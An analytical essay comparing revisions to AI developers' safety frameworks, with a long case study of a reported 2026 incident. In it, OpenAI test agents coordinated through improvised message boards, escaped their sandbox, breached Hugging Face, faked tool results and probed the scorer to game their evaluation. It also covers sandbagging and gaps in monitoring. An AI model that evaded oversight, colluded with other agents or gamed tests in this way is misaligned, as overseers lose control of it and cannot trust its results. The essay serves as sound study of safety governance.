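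OpenAI's view of manipulation risk has hardly changed since 2025. It still believes that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before release. A good argument for this is that an influence operation may consist of thousands of harmless-looking messages from many accounts, which no test of a single conversation would reveal. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, and it can't cover a model that people download and run on their own computers.

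The Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside the new legal document, so OpenAI now has one list of risks that includes manipulation and one that doesn't. The two documents also define severe harm differently, so a risk may count as severe under one but not the other. The legal document covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

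### Persuasion tests in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests persuasion directly. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* covers five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The laboratory tested 13 models from Chinese and American developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In separate exercises, it tested whether models could change people's opinions on controversial subjects over several turns of conversation and whether they could influence other AI agents.

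Depending on the model, between 82.2% and 98.8% of the attempts to change opinions succeeded. The laboratory counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, so someone who moved from 50 to 51 on a 100-point scale would count as much as someone who changed sides. The results show that models can usually shift an opinion at least slightly, but not whether any model would reach OpenAI's old High level or Google DeepMind's critical level, both of which concern effects on a much larger scale.

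Larger models weren't consistently more persuasive, and some smaller ones did better. If this holds up, companies can't reliably estimate a model's persuasiveness from its general ability, so they have reason to test it separately.

The laboratory says it revised version 1.0 because reasoning models and AI agents had developed quickly. Its public summary of version 1.5 describes the earlier version only as covering "several categories", so readers need the older report to learn which ones the laboratory added, dropped or redrew. According to the summary's written findings, no model got past production-grade cyber defences, but this contradicts the table of results, which gives three models a score of 0.333 in the scenario with active defences. Such a mismatch can arise when writers carry over a conclusion from an older version, though it may have another cause.

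### Places for risks that don't yet qualify

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework introduced "research categories" for capabilities that fail at least one of the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for these and to publishing summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and decides whether to recommend a change to the framework.

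Some of these capabilities belong in a separate group because they make other tests unreliable. Sandbagging does no direct harm, but a model that hides its knowledge of biology could pass as harmless. OpenAI proposes finding a way to elicit the model's real performance or, if that fails, assuming a cautious upper bound.

Research categories partly solve a problem with the "measurable" criterion by giving the company somewhere to record dangers it can't yet test for, but risks could also stay in them indefinitely. OpenAI lists making autonomous replication a tracked category as a potential response, but sets no date for doing so and no result that would require it. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should have kept replication and long-range autonomy as tracked categories from the start, and pointed to a new benchmark that suggested models were already close to replicating by themselves. A year later,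 OpenAI's legal framework included tiers for loss of control, but described them as exploratory except where they concern AI improving itself.

Persuasion would have fitted among the research categories, because OpenAI describes them as being for risks that don't meet the criteria and was still studying persuasion. The company gave no reason for leaving persuasion out of this group as well.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) added "tracked capability levels", an intermediate step below its critical levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. (OpenAI's framework uses "tracked" for its most serious category.) A model that reaches a tracked level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, while one that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case. So far there are two tracked levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological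 and nuclear weapons and one for "stealth and situational awareness".

Google DeepMind already had alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may be approaching a critical level. A tracked level describes a danger in its own right, so the company has to respond even if the model is far from the critical level. In the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes this but finds the definitions of both levels vague. The two weapons levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and the framework doesn't define the boundary between them.

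Google DeepMind's stealth level has nearly the same definition as "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1" in version 3.0 of its framework. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. In 2025 this was a critical level, but only as an illustration, with no rules for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. In 2026 it became a tracked level, which sounds less serious, but the rules are stricter in this respect because they now require periodic risk assessments that also cover high-risk uses inside the company.

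Version 3.0 also had a second level, for models that could undermine control even while people monitored their written reasoning, but version 3.1 has no equivalent. This gap is notable because Google DeepMind suggests such monitoring as one of the safeguards for the stealth level, and the missing level described the point at which monitoring would stop working.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework tightened one rule but also made it easier to avoid a reassessment. Under version 3.0, a later version of a model needed a new risk assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, the company must also believe that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It may run lighter tests to check this. The extra condition saves work on harmless updates but, like Meta's rule for updating its reports, requires a judgement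 about risk before the full assessment.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic changed a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy rather than a risk category. Version 3 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

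The argument for this condition is that if the most careful developer stops alone, the others will continue, and the public will get similar models a little later from companies with weaker safeguards. The careful developer would also lose money and influence it could have used to improve safety elsewhere.

The argument against the change is that a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, which is when the new version doesn't require a pause. If every leading developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause while they were level with each other, even if all of them thought their models were dangerous. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

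A similar dispute had followed OpenAI's revision in 2025. Version 2 lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the clause because it would at least oblige OpenAI to admit what it was doing, but doubts that the company would stay ahead of its rival on safety.

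Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. The GovAI review recommends that Google DeepMind consider similar reports, and notes that Anthropic will seek outside review of its own reports under certain conditions. The public could learn more about a model's dangers from such reports than from the old policy. But they don't replace a pledge to pause, since a company can publish an accurate account of a serious risk and continue without pausing.

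### When old and new results no longer match

Even a well-justified revision has a cost, because results under a new definition can't simply continue the old series. Suppose the company with the coding agent decides that counting leaked passwords is too narrow. From now on, a run also counts as a failure if the agent uses any password that its task didn't require. The old agent failed 40 of 200 runs under the old definition, and the new agent fails 60 of 200 under the new one, so it looks as if the agent has become more dangerous. The company then tests both agents under both definitions:

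| | Failures under the old definition | Failures under the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 40 | 90 |
| New agent | 10 | 60 |

The new agent is safer by either definition. The apparent increase from 40 to 60 came entirely from the change in what counts as a failure.

A company should test several models under both definitions if it can. In this example the new definition adds 50 failures for each agent, but a third agent might never leak a password and still often use stray passwords it finds. Regrading the records of old runs takes less work than repeating them, but it works only if the old test gave the agent a chance to do what the new definition counts as a failure. For example, a grader can't find misuse of a password that wasn't in the old test environment.

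OpenAI's 2025 revision changed the threshold for a Critical rating in two domains. Under the 2023 beta, a model was rated Critical if it enabled anyone, even without training, to create a known biological threat. In version 2, that ability fits only the description of High. In cybersecurity, Critical became easier to reach. The beta's first route to Critical was finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", and version 2 requires this only for many well-defended critical systems. An unchanged model could therefore move from Critical to High in biology and from High to Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI was using the easier cybersecurity definition when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in 2026.

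Version 2 of OpenAI's framework also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in how the company ran it. The reason is fair, but gradual change is harder to see without those levels. Mowshowitz had used the old scale to estimate that GPT-4 Turbo was slightly above Medium for cyber. On the new scale, a model far below High and one just short of it get the same result.

### Telling learning from loosening

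A company may change a rule because it has learned something about the risk, or loosen a rule because it has become inconvenient. A less demanding rule can be reasonable if good evidence shows that a precaution was unnecessary. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but four checks can help them judge a revision.

If a company cites new evidence for changing its list of risks, such as a test result, an incident or a published study, critics can examine that evidence. New criteria or a new law may be good reasons for a change, but they don't show that the danger has grown or shrunk.

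When assessing a change to a framework, it matters whether a model was already near a threshold. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models approached them. Such timing doesn't prove that a company is evading its rules, because people also examine a rule most closely when they are about to apply it. OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and it decided to rewrite the framework in August 2026, when Astra was close to that level. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 lets the company respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense after a false alarm, but outsiders would need to see both thresholds and the test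 results to know that the alarm was false.

Readers need the old text of a framework to see what changed, because a company's own list of changes may leave things out. Mowshowitz warns that the list in version 2 of OpenAI's framework is incomplete. AGORA keeps a plain-text copy of the beta version of that framework, and Google DeepMind lists all four versions of its own framework by date on its page *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

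When a company changes how it defines a risk, people can compare old and new results if it tests some models under both definitions. If it stops testing for that risk altogether, nobody can tell whether the risk later grew.

| Revision | New evidence cited? | Threshold near? | Old text public? | Results comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion (2025) | No, new criteria | No score given with the change | Yes | No, tests before release ended |
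| OpenAI lists manipulation (2026) | No, legal duties | No threshold set | Yes | No, it has no tiers |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation (2025) | Its own research, in general terms | Not stated | Yes | No earlier level to compare |
| Google DeepMind adds tracked levels (2026) | No specific finding | Not stated | Yes | Partly, one definition barely changed |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (2026) | Reported reason is competition | Unclear | Yes | A commitment changed, not a test |
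| Shanghai AI Laboratory issues version 1.5 | Yes, new kinds of model | Not stated | Yes | Not shown in the summary |

The checks compare documents, but a company can loosen its practice long before it changes the text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised version 2 because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). According to his critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had already ignored that requirement, as well as the beta's promise of independent audits. It also calls the new wording on outside evaluation weaker but "more honest". If this is right, anyone who compared only the two versions would date the loosening too late.

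OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list of risks does poorly on these checks, even though some of its reasons were sound. Limiting a framework to mass casualties and enormous losses is a choice about scope that no experiment could show to be wrong, but evidence could test the claim that other measures would handle persuasion well enough. If OpenAI had kept running its old persuasion tests on a few new models each year and published the scores, people could have seen whether the risk was growing after its removal.

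## How the Hugging Face incident changed OpenAI's threat model

An accident can prompt a company to revise its threat model even when no scheduled review or new law requires it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published enough to show the old assumption, the one that replaced it, and the first checks on the new one.

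### The old assumption

Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that examined what its models wrote and did as they worked. OpenAI said in its August post on pacing model development that it had concentrated these monitors on internal deployments, where its own staff use a model, and on frontier training runs with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. It considered these the highest-risk work because they can combine a very capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

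A cyber test also combines a capable model with tools, and OpenAI switches off some safeguards during these tests to find out the most a model can do. But the test runs in a sandbox, which is isolated from the company's other systems and the public internet. If the isolation works, an agent inside the sandbox can do little harm, and the computing power for monitoring is more useful elsewhere.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reflected a similar view of where the danger lay. The 2025 version required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, High.

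OpenAI has given two accounts of its old monitoring that don't quite match. The August post lists frontier training runs among the work OpenAI watched most closely. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published later that month, says monitoring had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". The difference affects the remedy because some of the behaviour behind the incident first appeared in training runs. If OpenAI wasn't monitoring those runs, wider coverage could fix the problem. If it was, the monitors missed the behaviour, and running them in more places would not be enough.

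### The attack and the earlier warnings

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent has to turn that flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, starting on 7 July. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and some assigned work to others. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which reached parts of the company's production systems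 between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, after a separate internal alert, and said so publicly the next day.

Several warnings preceded the break-in. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by the next day others were finding and adding similar notes. Later that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI found that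 they had gained administrator access to an internal service. It rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

These repairs addressed particular weaknesses but left in place the assumption that separate agents would act separately. Within about a day, a new group of agents set up another message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the agents' communication mattered. The staff who handled the June alert had evidence against one of the threat model's assumptions, but they were deciding only whether to stop one test.

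### Did the agents want the answers or the scorer?

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face to steal answers to the test. The technical report in August kept this explanation and classed the behaviour as reward hacking.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer, the program that marks the test, worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task without doing it. But they had read the research paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for a way to make a false solution look genuine, and hoped Hugging Face held information about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had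 not switched on any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

To compare motives, METR had AI agents read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
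| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to settle the question. When the AI analysts picked one main motive for each agent, they judged that about 60% were after the scorer and about 30% were after solutions or records. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might look for a record of someone else's attempt to learn how the scorer had marked it.

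The classification is fairly weak evidence. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or nearly so, and did not check the labels in detail. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The sample also includes agents that joined after the attack began, and their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it.

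A better reason to accept METR's account is that the agents already had the flags, so stealing answers doesn't explain why they spent days faking evidence and studying the scorer. The theft explanation is still partly right, because they downloaded a private dataset from a related test.

The two accounts suggest different precautions. If agents attack to get answers, a company should keep the solutions out of their reach. If they attack to fool the scorer, hiding the solutions would not remove their main reason for attacking. The company would need to protect the scorer, remove tasks that nobody can complete, and let agents report that a task is impossible without losing marks. Telling the agents that nobody checked their methods might have prevented the break-in, but they would then have submitted false solutions, and OpenAI would have overestimated their abilities.

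Neither set of precautions deals with agents that joined because another agent asked them to. METR found that some agents, to help the others, took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in the test. To prevent this, a company would have to keep agents from communicating or train them to distrust requests that arrive through unofficial channels.

### What "reward hacking" leaves open

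The coding model that wrote a false delivery-charge program may have copied the answers because its instructions were ambiguous, the task was too hard, or earlier training had rewarded shortcuts. The investigators found evidence on all three explanations for the ExploitGym agents.

Ambiguous instructions seem the least likely explanation. METR found that the instructions clearly allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and that agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. Some set limits for themselves. When one agent asked the others for consent to email a researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, although the agents were already using a computer they had broken into. However, the agents may have treated messages from other agents as further instructions.

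Difficulty probably contributed a great deal. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. For each task, that is a rate about 47 times as high as for the others:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Agents with impossible tasks presumably keep working longer, so working time may explain part of the effect of difficulty.

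OpenAI also reviewed records of the research model's earlier training and found that the model had increasingly probed parts of its environment that it was not supposed to use, and was sometimes rewarded for it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received the reward.

This is consistent with the third cause, but nobody has published a comparison with a model that lacked those rewards, so it is unclear how much difference that cause made. OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave the training causes out of METR's investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data and run ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. Such a test would be close to the third comparison in the delivery example.

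OpenAI summarized the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The individual parts were not rare, though the combination may have been. According to the company's timeline, agents left each other messages in May and took over an internal service in June. OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

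METR also searched the transcripts for agents that had considered telling a human, and found between three and six, none of which did. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. In Petri's invented scenarios, by contrast, models had sometimes tried to report even harmless conduct by the organisations they worked for. A threat model that assumes one agent will report another therefore needs evidence from conditions similar to those the agents actually work in.

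### Which changes were structural

OpenAI has changed its safeguards a good deal since July. A new safeguard usually shows which belief the company has given up, though it isn't itself a change to a threat model.

| Change at OpenAI | Belief it replaces or adjusts | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors cover all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Some research runs are safe enough to leave unmonitored | Structural |
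| High-risk work gets no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a controlled cache | Blocking the direct route is enough | Structural |
| Several independent barriers surround each run | The sandbox will hold | Structural |
| Training and tests cover how agents respond to each other through unverified channels | Separate agents act separately | Structural |
| Staff get set levels of severity for reporting misaligned behaviour | The usual safety and security categories cover what agents do | Structural |
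| More training and tests against deception and reward hacking | How common these known problems are | Parameter update |
| Monitors aim to alert staff within 30 minutes | How quickly staff need to react | Parameter update |

*Path to Astra*, from September, supports reading this as a change to the structure of OpenAI's threat model. In it, OpenAI treats a misaligned model acting without a malicious user as a separate route to cyber harm, and applies this to internal development as well as to released products. The company with the coding agent made the same revision when it dropped the assumption that trouble starts with an outsider. Classifying OpenAI's change this way still involves some judgement, because OpenAI could have extended its monitoring just because it raised its estimate of a risk already on its list.

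The new monitoring system uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text that a model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The 30 minutes start once the system has raised a concern, so they don't include any delay in detecting it. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

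OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This will create pressure to exempt runs that look harmless, which is how the old gap in monitoring arose. A written lapse condition could help, such as one that suspends approval for a test whenever its monitoring is off.

The monitoring rule also goes further than the Preparedness Framework, because it applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only at the High level. OpenAI therefore changed its practice before changing the framework.

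OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it was holding back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence that the model behaved as intended. This comes close to requiring a safety case before training, since the run has to wait for evidence. But the August post doesn't say how much evidence would be enough, so a reviewer would have no specific claim to dispute.

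The reporting rules may be as important as the monitors. OpenAI is writing a protocol that will list behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and specify who can stop a run. Under such a rule, the message board alone would have been reason enough to escalate the June alert. But the list may not include the next unexpected behaviour. OpenAI plans to use alignment audits to look for failures that its existing tests don't cover, which could help if auditors can report findings that don't fit any category.

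### Checks on the revised model

OpenAI tested the new monitoring against the July events. It concluded that the system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is only weak evidence that the system would catch other incidents, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it built and tuned the system.

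OpenAI could make the test harder by building a version of the monitor from only the May and June events and running it on the July events. It could also use planted flaws, as in AuditBench, without telling the people who run the monitors what the flaws are.

The replay also leaves out how people respond to an alert. In June, OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the breach, but the test continued. Staff are more likely to dismiss alarms if most are false. OpenAI's account of the replay doesn't give a false alarm rate, but if the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000 agents, a test with 30,000 agents would produce 30 false alarms, and staff would have half an hour to settle each one.

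It is also unclear whether monitors can trust the records they read. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained tool results the agents had faked. These were all small, obvious experiments that seemed meant for the automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors use different records from the ones METR received, but a company that relies on monitoring should test this directly.

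According to Axios, OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective tests, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. In one such test, models attacked outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often with a released product's instructions and software as without them. This is useful evidence about customers' use of the models, but it is less relevant to the cyber tests, which OpenAI deliberately runs without some production safeguards.

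On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and sent a query to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. This incident did far less harm than the one in July, but the revised safeguards evidently still had a gap that the replay had not revealed.

### Old events that a new question uncovered

Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it found more cases in its old records. By 28 July, it had found that its models had used exposed passwords to enter a few accounts on other services, in some cases during unrelated tests. It later searched millions of records from past training and tests and learned that the agents' cheating had increased during training.

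After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic discovered that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and it announced this on 30 July. Before that discovery, a count of Anthropic's known incidents would have left out all three. A developer that had seen no such incidents by July might have had safer models, or it might never have looked for incidents.

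Companies can make such searches routine by checking stored records from earlier models whenever they add a scenario to their threat model. These searches cost much less than waiting for the next incident, but they can reveal only what the records contain and what someone thinks to look for.

### The framework itself

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI wants the new version to combine monitoring, alignment and security during both training and release. It set no publication date, and on 1 September it still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra.

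Until OpenAI publishes the new version of its framework, its stricter practice is set out only in blog posts and a technical report, so the company could relax it without amending the framework. If the new version includes the wider monitoring and the capability level at which it begins, outsiders will at least be able to see when OpenAI changes either.
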